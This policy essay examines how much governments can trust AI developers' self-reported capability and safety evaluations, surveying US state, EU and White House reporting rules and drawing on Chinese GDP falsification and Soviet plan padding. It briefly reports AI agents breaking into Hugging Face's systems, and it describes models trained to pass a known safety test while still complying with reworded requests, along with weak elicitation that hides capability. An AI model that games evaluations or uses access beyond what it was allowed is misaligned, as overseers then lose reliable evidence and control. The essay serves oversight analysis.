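# How far to trust the AI capability and safety figures that developers report to governments

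## What AI developers report to governments, and what depends on the figures

Companies that build advanced AI models test what those models can do and how safely they behave, and report the results to governments, customers and the public. The company usually designs, runs, scores and writes up the tests itself. Governments increasingly rely on the results. Laws in the European Union and several American states require the largest developers to publish or submit them, and a developer's sales, reputation and legal risk can depend on them.

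Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published one such figure in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those without the model averaged 25 percent, and those with it averaged 63 percent. Anthropic reported the ratio, 2.53, as the model's "uplift". It released the model under stricter safeguards than it had used before because it could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone seeking such a weapon.

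An official who relies on the 2.53 figure has to assume several things that the figure can't show. The two groups must have been similar, and large enough that the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The participants must have had the model at full strength, because refusals would make it look less dangerous than it is. The scoring must have measured real danger rather than tidy writing. The company must not have left out a second trial with a worse result. Someone also has to decide how much uplift is too much. The card describes some of these conditions, but Anthropic wrote it, so the official would be relying on the company's own account of them.

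The 2.53 is a self-report, meaning that the party being judged measured and submitted it. It is not a target, which is a level that someone with authority over the reporter sets and expects the reporter to reach, with rewards or punishments attached. A threshold is the exact value at which a figure changes from fail to pass or brings extra duties. If a ministry refused a licence to any model that answered more than 5 percent of dangerous questions, the 5 percent would be both a target and a threshold.

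Developers' figures also differ in what they measure. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as writing working attack software. A safety evaluation tests how the model behaves or how well its safeguards hold, for instance how often it refuses to write that software when a user asks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in its list of what developers could report to governments, with evidence of dangerous capabilities under "risks and harms" and alignment methods and safeguards under "mitigations". The distinction matters to officials because a model with excellent safeguards can still have dangerous capabilities, and its good safety score no longer applies if the safeguards fail.

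### Why the motive can point either way

Whether a developer wants a high or low score depends on who will read it. A bank that wants to secure its systems will pay more for a model that scores high at finding flaws in software, so a high score helps the developer's sales. But a high score for the same ability on a test for dangerous capabilities may oblige the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or answer questions from a regulator, which can give it a reason to want a low score in its filing.

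A developer can often get both high and low scores without making a false statement, because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. The same model scores higher with good tools and many attempts than with a bare prompt and one attempt, and both results are real measurements.

Developers sometimes have reasons to report high danger scores, however. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that many saw this as an attempt to be responsible, but objected that it left the public dependent on the discretion of a few executives. An alarming result can also advertise how powerful a model is. In a prospectus, companies have a legal incentive to disclose risks, because investors can sue if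 a company hid them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a prospectus for Anthropic's share offering that set out the firm's commercial promise alongside warnings of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Safety evaluations are simpler to interpret because the developer nearly always wants a high score. Customers, regulators and investors all prefer a model whose safeguards hold.

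### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. He was generalising from a recent case. Officials had noticed a fairly stable relation between interest rates and the growth of the money supply and tried to steer the economy by it, but the relation broke down in the early 1970s. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

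The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the second observation in 1976, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more subject the indicator is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was a school programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, which paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Scores rose, but they were a poor measure of what the children had learned, and some teaching time had gone into raising them.

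Goodhart's law can apply even when developers are honest. If a developer trains its models hard on problems like those in a public benchmark, the score may rise faster than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Campbell's law covers cases where people change the measurement itself, such as when a developer quietly drops a test that gives awkward results or settles on the test conditions after seeing the scores.

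The size of the distortion, which neither law predicts, depends on how much the reporter stands to gain and how likely someone is to notice. For AI developers, both depend on the reporting rules.

### Who must report what, as of December 2026

As Kolt and colleagues recount, an executive order by President Biden required developers to give the US government the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The requirement applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and state laws and voluntary federal arrangements have replaced it. The European Union has its own binding law.

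| Rules | In force | Who measures | Who checks | Numerical target for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer | No compulsory audit; the attorney general can sue | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developer | New state oversight office and attorney general; no compulsory audit | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Developer | Outside auditor that the developer hires; attorney general | None |
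| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Developer, in some cases with outside evaluators | European Commission, which can run its own tests | None |
| US testing framework | Final in August 2026; voluntary | Government review, if the developer agrees | Not public | Not public |
| White House accord | September 2026; voluntary | Developer's internal team | Outside auditor that the developer hires; board committee | None published |

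California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is the model for the other two state laws. It covers developers of "frontier models", again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, it must send the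 state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

Each framework describes the thresholds that the developer uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, and what the developer will do when a model crosses one. The state doesn't set the tests or the thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers accountable.

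Sources disagree about how much checking comes with the act's transparency. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favorable. It argues that companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can then verify their claims. But it concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. For now the critics have the stronger argument, because the act gives officials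 documents to check but doesn't make anyone responsible for repeating the measurements.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The main difference is that the quarterly summaries and reports of serious incidents will go to an oversight office that New York is setting up inside its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has broad powers to make and enforce rules, and Morrison Foerster adds that the office may impose further reporting requirements. New York could therefore ask for more specific figures later without passing a new law.

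Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, and the law does move in that direction. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, lists material deviations and assesses internal controls. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but nothing in that list requires the auditor to rerun a capability evaluation, so a developer could pass its audit with a figure like the 2.53 that nobody outside the company has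 reproduced.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the developer can argue that its model does not. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter set their own tiers of risk, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose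 fines. None of the American state laws provides for the government to evaluate models itself.

The US federal government tests AI models only by agreement. By May 2026 its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hatheway, who considers its evaluations possibly rigorous but "not independent of industry influence". An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to test new models before release, and the White House completed it in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The government had not released the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under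 wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework may contain a numerical limit that a model should stay under, but an outsider could not have learned it from the August announcement.

The newest arrangement is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main promises: "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", which *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner,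 Mills and Curi, 2026) also reports. The accord came with no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

A White House task force on AI, which formally adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, met the six companies on 3 December. Each company promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the standards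 are internal, an auditor may end up assessing each company against standards that the company set itself.

### Where a number carries weight

Most of these rules require developers to test and disclose, but not to reach a particular score. China is the notable exception, because its filing rules for generative AI services set pass marks. Evidence from governments that rule by targets therefore has limited bearing on developers' reports. An official who misses a growth target may lose a promotion, but a developer that reports an uplift of 2.5 instead of 2.0 to California faces no penalty under the statute, as long as the report is honest and the company keeps the commitments in its framework.

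Some figures still have legal consequences. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines whether the state laws apply to a developer at all, and the developer counts the operations. A developer just under the threshold has a reason to count carefully and leave out doubtful items. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews these definitions each year, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

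The thresholds in a developer's own framework matter more. SB 53 makes compliance with the framework a legal duty, so a threshold that a company chose freely can become binding. If the framework promises costly safeguards, or a delay, once a model passes a certain score on a biology test, the model's score determines whether the company can release it on schedule. The company chooses the test, sets the threshold and measures the result. It also has a reason to avoid numbers, since a court can more easily find a breach of "above 50 percent" than of "a significant increase in risk". Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers discuss, among other choices, how much detail California should demand in these frameworks.

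Reported figures can also have consequences that no statute imposes. Large customers and investors compare models by their scores, and a bad audit under the White House accord could embarrass a company. An official reading a reported figure can start by asking what would have happened to the company if the figure had been different. If very little would have happened, the experience of states that governed by targets has little bearing on the figure, and ordinary error is the bigger worry.

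### Why look at China and the Soviet Union

AI offers only a short record of how developers report figures when something valuable depends on them. The reporting laws are new and cover few developers, and outsiders have repeated only some of the measurements. China and the Soviet Union offer a longer record, because for decades thousands of Chinese local officials and Soviet factory managers reported figures that their careers or bonuses depended on. Historians and economists have since compared many of those figures with evidence that the officials and managers did not control, such as satellite records of night lights over Chinese provinces. From these comparisons they can estimate how much people distorted the figures, in which direction, and what made them do it less.

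AI companies differ from these reporters in ways that should make some kinds of lying harder. Their private owners can sue if executives mislead them, and their competitors can buy access to their public models and test them. Courts and the press also scrutinize them. In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a class action in California cited the state's new transparency law against OpenAI, Duball reports. That same autumn, The New York Times, working from company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the break-in. A Soviet factory manager who padded an output report had no shareholders or rival firms to fear, and newspapers seldom acted on their own.

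Other differences favour the developer. A Soviet ministry could send inspectors into any factory it ran to count the tractors. Hatheway notes that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Outside researchers without ties to a developer often cannot get full access to the model. Competitors can test only the models on sale, not those a company keeps for its own use. For those internal models, California's emergency office relies on the developer's quarterly summary.

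## Judging the motive to distort, from the record of Chinese officials

An official who receives a self-reported figure can rarely re-measure it on the spot, but can usually work out what the reporter stood to gain from it. China's local leaders are a good case because what they stand to gain is unusually easy to see. They report the economic growth of their own territory, the Communist Party decides their next job, and outsiders can often guess the date of that decision from a leader's age. Researchers have used those dates to find out when leaders distort their growth figures more.

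### How cadre evaluation works

Cadre evaluation grades party and state officials, known as cadres, against targets set from above, and the party uses the grades in deciding promotions. China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, prefecture-level cities, counties and townships. Most of the research concerns prefecture-level cities, which typically have one to eight million people. Each has two heads, a party secretary and a mayor, and the provincial party's personnel office manages both careers.

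The party set a national policy for grading officials in 1993, as Zeng and Zhou (2023) explain in *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China*. The four criteria were political integrity, competence, diligence and actual achievements. Achievements carried more than 60 percent of the weight, and evaluators generally measured them by local GDP growth. New guidelines in 2014 reduced the role of GDP and gave more weight to environmental protection, political loyalty and government debt.

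Growth targets rise as they pass down the hierarchy. The central government announces a national target each March. Provinces then usually set theirs higher, and cities often set theirs above their province's, according to SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a Stanford research centre's summary of work by Chang, Wang and Xiong. The summary attributes this to how leaders are graded. Those who want promotion must meet or exceed their targets, and an ambitious target also pushes the level below to deliver more. If every city in a province aims higher than the province does, the governor can also reach the provincial target even when a few cities miss theirs.

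In the 2000s this did little harm, because the economy often outgrew the national target by more than two percentage points. Growth slowed after 2010 and the targets became hard to reach. Over the following decade, the average city fell a cumulative 18.4 points short of its own targets. The cities reported these growth rates themselves, so many leaders evidently admitted to missing their targets. Many also borrowed to get closer, and local government debt rose by about 0.76 percent of GDP for each point of shortfall. Pressure to meet a target can therefore lead to wasteful spending as well as false figures, and an official who checks only for false reporting will miss the spending.

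Reported growth also rose at each step down the hierarchy. In *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification*, Ni and Jiang (2024) calculate that from 1999 to 2016 it averaged 9.33 percent in the national statistics, 11.06 percent in the provincial statistics and 11.73 percent in the city statistics. Some of this gap may be unintentional, since two cities can both count the output of a company that operates in both. But Ni and Jiang point out that each local government controlled the statistics bureau that calculated its GDP, and they argue that lower officials had stronger reasons to inflate the result and less supervision. Their immediate superiors had little reason to object, because a governor graded on the province's growth would not benefit from exposing a city's inflated figures.

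### When reported growth drifts from the evidence

If officials distort figures to advance their careers, the distortion should grow when a career decision is near. Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist, tested this in a 2016 study of 30 Chinese provinces, using data from 2000 to 2009. He reasoned that leaders have less reason to alter electricity statistics than GDP statistics, because their superiors pay less attention to the electricity statistics. In years when a province changed its party secretary or governor, the gap between GDP growth and electricity growth was about one percentage point wider than in other years. The difference remained after Wallace allowed for industrial growth and the size of the service sector, which affect how much electricity an economy needs.

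Zeng and Zhou object that this method treats a point of electricity growth as equal to a point of GDP growth. They add that turnover years are a poor guide to motive, because nearly every leader always wants promotion and many move in other years. They used age instead. The party did not promote mayors once they reached 58, so a mayor of 57 had a last chance at promotion that an otherwise similar mayor of 58 did not. In data from 2003 to 2013, mayors who were still eligible reported growth 3.4 points higher, in a sample where growth averaged about 11 percent. Yet the two groups barely differed in night lights measured by satellite, electricity use or the number of new firms. The result held when they compared the same mayors before and after the cut-off.

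After 2013, when GDP counted for less in evaluations, the difference disappeared. This is the best evidence in the Chinese research that weakening a reward can reduce distortion. The lower weight on GDP may not be the only cause, however. The national statistics bureau began collecting data directly from larger companies in 2012, and at about the same time President Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption made any offence riskier.

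Yi, in *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, studied 536 city party secretaries and 583 mayors who served between 2010 and 2015. In practice, a secretary's last chance of a provincial post with real authority, such as vice-governor, came at 56. Cities publish a year's GDP the following March, so the figure for the year a secretary was 55 was the last that could help win such a post. Secretaries aged 55 reported growth 0.7 percentage points higher than secretaries of other ages, and the extra growth did not appear in night lights or electricity use. Yi found no such rise at any age from 50 to 54. In provinces where promotions were scarcest, the excess at 55 was about one percentage point.

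One can also estimate from Yi's results how much the secretaries gained. Each extra percentage point of reported growth was associated with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance of promotion, which averaged 9 percent a year. An extra 0.7 points of growth would therefore have raised a secretary's chance from about 9 percent to 9.6 percent. If that was the whole gain, it was small for the risk of falsifying official statistics, unless the secretaries thought the risk was even smaller. The estimate of 0.7 points is also far below Zeng and Zhou's 3.4, though the two studies cover different posts, ages and years. Their results agree much more closely on the direction of the distortion than on its size.

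Not every city official benefited from inflated growth figures. Yi found that the excess at 55 came mainly from cities where the mayor was new. Experienced mayors were likely to succeed the secretary soon, and would then have had to show further growth on top of an inflated figure. They therefore had a reason to restrain the secretary, and enough standing to refuse to cooperate. Zeng and Zhou similarly found that new mayors tended to report lower growth in their first year if their predecessor had been under strong pressure to impress. They also recount that a governor of Inner Mongolia acknowledged that a predecessor had inflated the region's revenue figures.

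Researchers disagree about when in a career the temptation is greatest:

- **Early in a county leader's tenure.** Chen, Qiao and Zhu (2021), in *Chasing or cheating?*, compared counties around the local party congresses of 2006 and 2007, using night lights to estimate how much each had inflated its GDP. Officials early in their tenure, who expected a better chance of promotion, inflated more than those later on. The effect was smaller where superiors or local people held officials more strongly to account.
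- **Late in a city leader's first term.** *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, a World Bank study, found that exaggeration in cities rose through the top leader's first term and peaked in its last year. Political rivals also reinforced each other's exaggeration.
- **In years of a national party congress.** Shen (2024), in *Cheat and Get Promoted*, compared reported growth with night lights in 330 cities from 1998 to 2020, and found that the gap between them widened in those years.

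The first two results conflict on timing, but both fit the idea that leaders exaggerate most when they think promotion is within reach. Ni and Jiang found, across 287 cities, that younger leaders falsified less than older colleagues and delivered more real growth. This is harder to fit, because younger leaders have more years to enjoy a promotion and so should falsify more. Ni and Jiang think younger leaders can produce growth more easily and so have less need to invent it. The motive to distort thus depends partly on how hard it is to reach the target honestly.

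The same pattern appears in population figures. Under the one-child policy, the central government set provincial targets for population growth, and local birth-planning offices reported the results. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) followed 697 mayors between 1985 and 2000 and compared their reported growth rates with rates later reconstructed from census records. Among mayors who reported meeting the target, a reported rate lower by one person per thousand was associated with a 13 percent higher chance of promotion (about 1.7 percentage points). The census-based rate did not predict promotion. The provinces seem to have tried to promote the most capable mayors, but in practice they rewarded good reports. The statistical evidence for a difference between the effects of the reported and census-based rates is modest, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08.

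The gap between reported and census birth rates shrank by about 0.3 births per thousand in the year before a census or a national fertility survey. Most of the change came from fewer actual births, and the reported rates hardly moved. The mayors apparently responded to the coming check by enforcing the policy harder. Since enforcement included coerced abortions and sterilizations, a more accurate figure in those years could mean greater harm to the people under the policy.

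### Does growth really decide promotion?

The usual explanation of these findings is the "tournament" model, in which officials at the same level compete on economic growth and the winners are promoted. It became popular after a 2005 study of provincial leaders by Li and Zhou, and economists have used it to explain both China's rapid growth and its false statistics. Researchers dispute whether officials win promotion this way, and the answer may differ by level of government.

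*Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, by Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, found a positive correlation between economic growth and the promotion of provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. The correlation was stronger for leaders who had once worked alongside top politicians, so high growth seems to have helped most when a leader already had a patron.

Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, compared several levels of government and argued that performance matters more for promotion at lower levels, while loyalty and connections matter most near the top. That seems plausible, because a province has many county leaders to compare and the centre knows its few governors personally. But evidence from the cities is mixed. Landry's earlier study, *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, found that economic performance had little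 effect on whether mayors rose or fell between 1990 and 2000.

The sharpest challenge comes from the economist Michael Wiebe, who collected new data on the leaders of prefecture-level cities. Wiebe's *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) reports no correlation between the cities' growth rates and their leaders' promotions. Wiebe also reanalysed the data behind three published papers, and concludes in *Essays in Chinese political economy* that there is no evidence of promotion by merit at this level.

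One possible reply, based on Yi's study, is that a researcher who mixed all promotions together could miss the effect of growth. Many promotions are honorary seats in provincial assemblies, which reward long service, and growth did not predict them. Growth did predict promotion to posts with authority, but only for party secretaries and only when measured by the latest published figure. A sceptic could answer that a link found for only one post, one kind of promotion and one year's figure may result from choices made in the analysis. Zeng and Zhou, unlike Yi, found a link for mayors. For prefecture-level cities, the evidence supports at most a modest effect of reported growth on promotion.

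If growth has only a weak effect on promotion, something else may help to explain why officials inflate the figures. They may act on what they believe about the promotion system. The written criteria gave growth a large weight for two decades, and a leader who could not see how the party really decided had good reason to take them seriously. Wallace suggests that leaders may also inflate growth to show superiors that they understand the political game, or to stop the centre from sending in a reformer.

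Weak penalties are another explanation, and they matter more because the gains in Yi's data are small. When the penalty is light, even a small or uncertain reward can be enough to motivate cheating. In Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017), the worst penalty listed for an individual who manipulated data is expulsion from the party, and the risks "seem quite acceptable" to local officials. The article describes 39 companies in Hengshan county, Hunan, that reported a combined output of 4.4 billion yuan when they had produced 580 million. A Fujian province rule on birth statistics, which Suárez Serrato and colleagues reproduce, was milder still: officials who broke it lost credit in their annual evaluation, and the province noted the matter on their personnel record.

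### The campaign of 2026

China's leaders know about the problem and have tried several times to change what officials are rewarded for. After the 2014 guidelines, they tried again in 2018, when officials told Caixin Global in *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018) that the move from judging rapid growth to judging its quality would take time and further reforms. The latest attempt, a five-month campaign to teach officials a "correct understanding of governance performance", began in late February 2026.

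The campaign covered officials from the county level up. The Star's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* reported that it targeted problems including deception, reckless borrowing for construction, and prestige projects. The state news agency Xinhua wrote, in an article The Star quoted, that "governance performance is not defined solely by cold, hard numbers." The party also told officials to base their performance targets on research and practical conditions. It deliberately timed the campaign to coincide with leadership changes up to the provincial level, which had begun ahead of the national party congress in 2027. A researcher at Tsinghua University expected the campaign to influence who was promoted.

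Early reporting suggested that officials did not know what to do differently. *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance* (Chen, 2026) reported that many provincial leaders played it safe by repeating the central government's slogans. Tang Dajie, a researcher at a Chinese think tank, said officials were confused because Beijing had not explained how it would change the appraisal of growth. A mayor who is told that growth matters less, but not what will replace it, may reasonably keep reporting high growth.

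In August, a meeting of the party's leading group on party building concluded that the campaign had resolved "prominent issues" and regulated the conduct of leading officials, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). The party was assessing its own campaign, and the state news agency's report gives no figures that an outsider could use to judge the result. Xi also called for better "differentiated" assessment, meaning criteria that vary with local conditions, which suggests that the grading still needed work.

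The research gives some reason to doubt that the 2026 campaign will reduce distortion. Distortion fell after 2013, when the evaluation rules changed, but the 2026 campaign mainly changed what officials heard about the rules. The campaign also coincided with a round of leadership changes, when Wallace's and Shen's results suggest officials will inflate growth figures more. Growth figures for 2026 and 2027 will be a fair test of the campaign once researchers can compare them with independent evidence.

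### Four questions about motive

The Chinese evidence suggests four questions to ask about any self-reported figure: how much depends on that one number, how soon the reward or penalty will come, who will receive it, and whether the reporter's superior also gains. Suppose an AI developer sends California a summary of one capability evaluation, in which its new model scored 46 percent on a test of dangerous biology. Under the company's own framework, a score above 50 percent would require stronger safeguards and delay the release by two months.

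Four percentage points on this test are the difference between releasing the model on schedule and losing two months of sales, and the company gains only from a low score. The official should therefore worry about understatement, for instance through weak elicitation, and hardly at all about exaggeration. If the framework also required a panel of biologists to judge the model independently, the company would gain less by lowering the test score.

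The date of the test shows how soon the reward would come. Yi's secretaries inflated only the last figure that could still help them. If the developer ran the test in the last two weeks before an announced release, the evaluators knew that a score of 51 would put the release at risk. A score from months earlier, before anyone had set a release date, deserves less suspicion. So the official should ask when the company ran the test and whether it repeated the test after seeing the first result.

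The gain from a distorted score also goes to particular people. An evaluator on a fixed salary may be indifferent to the result, while the head of the product may have a bonus or shares that depend on the release. Staff who would have to handle misuse of the model after release may prefer an honest score because, like the mayors who expected to succeed their secretary, they would have to deal with the consequences of a false one. Their signature on the evaluation would be a better reason to trust it than the product head's.

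Inside the company, the evaluator's superiors also gain from a low score, because the chief executive and the investors want the release on schedule. An evaluator who reports 51 may find that no one senior welcomes the result. California's emergency office is better placed to judge the filing than a Chinese provincial government would be, because no one grades the office on whether the model is released. That would change if the state had promised to use the model in its own services by a certain date. The official would then share the developer's interest in a low score, and someone else should judge the filing.

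These answers show that the developer had a strong motive to understate the score. They do not show that it did so, and the model may really have scored 46. If the developer had instead reported 62 and accepted the delay, the official could worry much less about this motive, because that score would have cost the developer two months of sales.

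## Knowing the forms distortion takes, from Soviet plan reports

An official who has worked out that a developer would prefer a lower score still needs to know how the developer could have produced one. Soviet factory and farm managers regularly reported how far they had fulfilled the state's plan, and party investigators and courts recorded the many ways some of them cheated. Most of these methods have a close counterpart in AI model testing.

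The Soviet leadership set priorities for the economy, planners turned these into quotas, and ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among enterprises. A factory's quota was usually a value in roubles at fixed prices, while a farm's was a weight or volume of food. Much of a manager's income depended on reaching the threshold of 100 percent of the quota.

### What the last percentage point was worth

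The economist Joseph Berliner estimated in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) that a factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. The historian Mark Harrison, who cites these figures, adds that the rest of the management team shared in the bonuses, so a director who missed the plan also let down colleagues. Repeated failure could lead to a reprimand or a worse job.

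For example, a director with a salary of 1,000 roubles a month and a bonus of 40 percent would earn 1,400 roubles at 100 percent of the plan, but only 1,000 at 99 percent. A director who reached 99 percent could gain the extra 400 roubles with a small lie.

In market economies too, accounting fraud seems to be more common at companies that pay large bonuses. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, cites a 2009 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Of the companies whose senior executives received no performance-related pay, 6.6 percent had experienced accounting fraud in the past year, compared with 15.5 percent of those where performance determined more than half of executives' pay. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that the bonuses caused the fraud.

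### Five forms of distortion

**Inventing output.** Russians called invented output *pripiski*, or "add-ons", usually known in English as padding. In November 1960 the government of Soviet Ukraine was short of potatoes for its industrial east, so it allowed farms to meet the plan with certificates for potatoes they would store until spring. Officials in the district of Ovruch issued certificates for 2,000 tons, and the state procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a ton. In spring there were no potatoes to ship, so the farms bought the missing 2,000 tons back at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton. The records showed that the farms had met their quota and the procurement office had made a normal profit, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the workers in the east went hungry. An AI developer would be padding if it reported results from tests it never ran, or claimed 1,000 trials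 after running 200.

**Borrowing from the next month.** On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it didn't complete the plan until 15 September. That left only half a month for September's tanks, and at the end of the month the factory still had 44 percent of them to build. On 2 October it reported fulfilling 100.3 percent of the September plan, which it finished on 15 October. The scheme was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers, who knew it hadn't earned the prize, began to grumble. An AI developer would do something similar if it reported that a model had a safeguard that engineers would finish some weeks after the release.

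**Counting the same goods twice.** In December 1958 the Krasny Kholm district, in Kalinin province, was about to miss its quota of 38.4 tons of dairy products. Local officials told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold the goods to the state, which had already bought them before. They obtained about 1.5 tons and lost money on it, because the shops charged more than the state paid. An AI developer also counts twice if it rewords one set of questions several times and presents the versions as independent tests.

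**A result can satisfy the measure without serving the user.** In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished so that they counted towards the year's plan. The buildings lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. The city administration had shared out a bonus of a million roubles for its 1959 results, but repairs to the housing added in 1958 and 1959 cost 27 million roubles. The AI equivalent would be a model that refuses every request in a well-known safety test, because its developer trained it on those requests, but answers them when a user changes the wording. Its score would be a real measurement, so an official who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

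**Hiding capacity** makes performance look worse than it is, while the other four forms make it look better. Planners used this year's results to set next year's quota, so a factory that produced all it could received a harder quota. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose planners add half of any surplus to the next quota. A factory with a quota of 100 that produces 110 earns its bonus, but then has to produce 105 to earn the next one, even if its steel arrives late. Its director may do better to produce 101 and not mention the spare machines.

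Soviet managers kept spare capacity in reserve. In 1952, for example, a textile factory near Vladimir met its plan by using more equipment than the plan allowed. Managers were cautious even when they lied, although the state paid generously for exceeding the plan. In the 16 fraud cases where Harrison found the manager's reported figure, the lowest was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. Soviet planners later tried a bonus formula meant to reward managers for reporting their capacity honestly.

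An AI developer hides capacity, as the Soviet director did, when it uses weak elicitation in a test of dangerous abilities, meaning it does too little to draw those abilities out. Its motive is slightly different. The director wanted to avoid a higher target the next year, while the developer wants to avoid extra duties for the model it has just tested. An official who checks only for exaggeration would miss both kinds of understatement.

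### What the archives contain

Before the Soviet archives opened, researchers depended on the censored press and on interviews with emigrants. The emigrants mostly described a system of small lies. Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson, who interviewed former Soviet statisticians, concluded that padding was widespread but "not as a general rule large". Harrison later compared these accounts with two sets of internal records.

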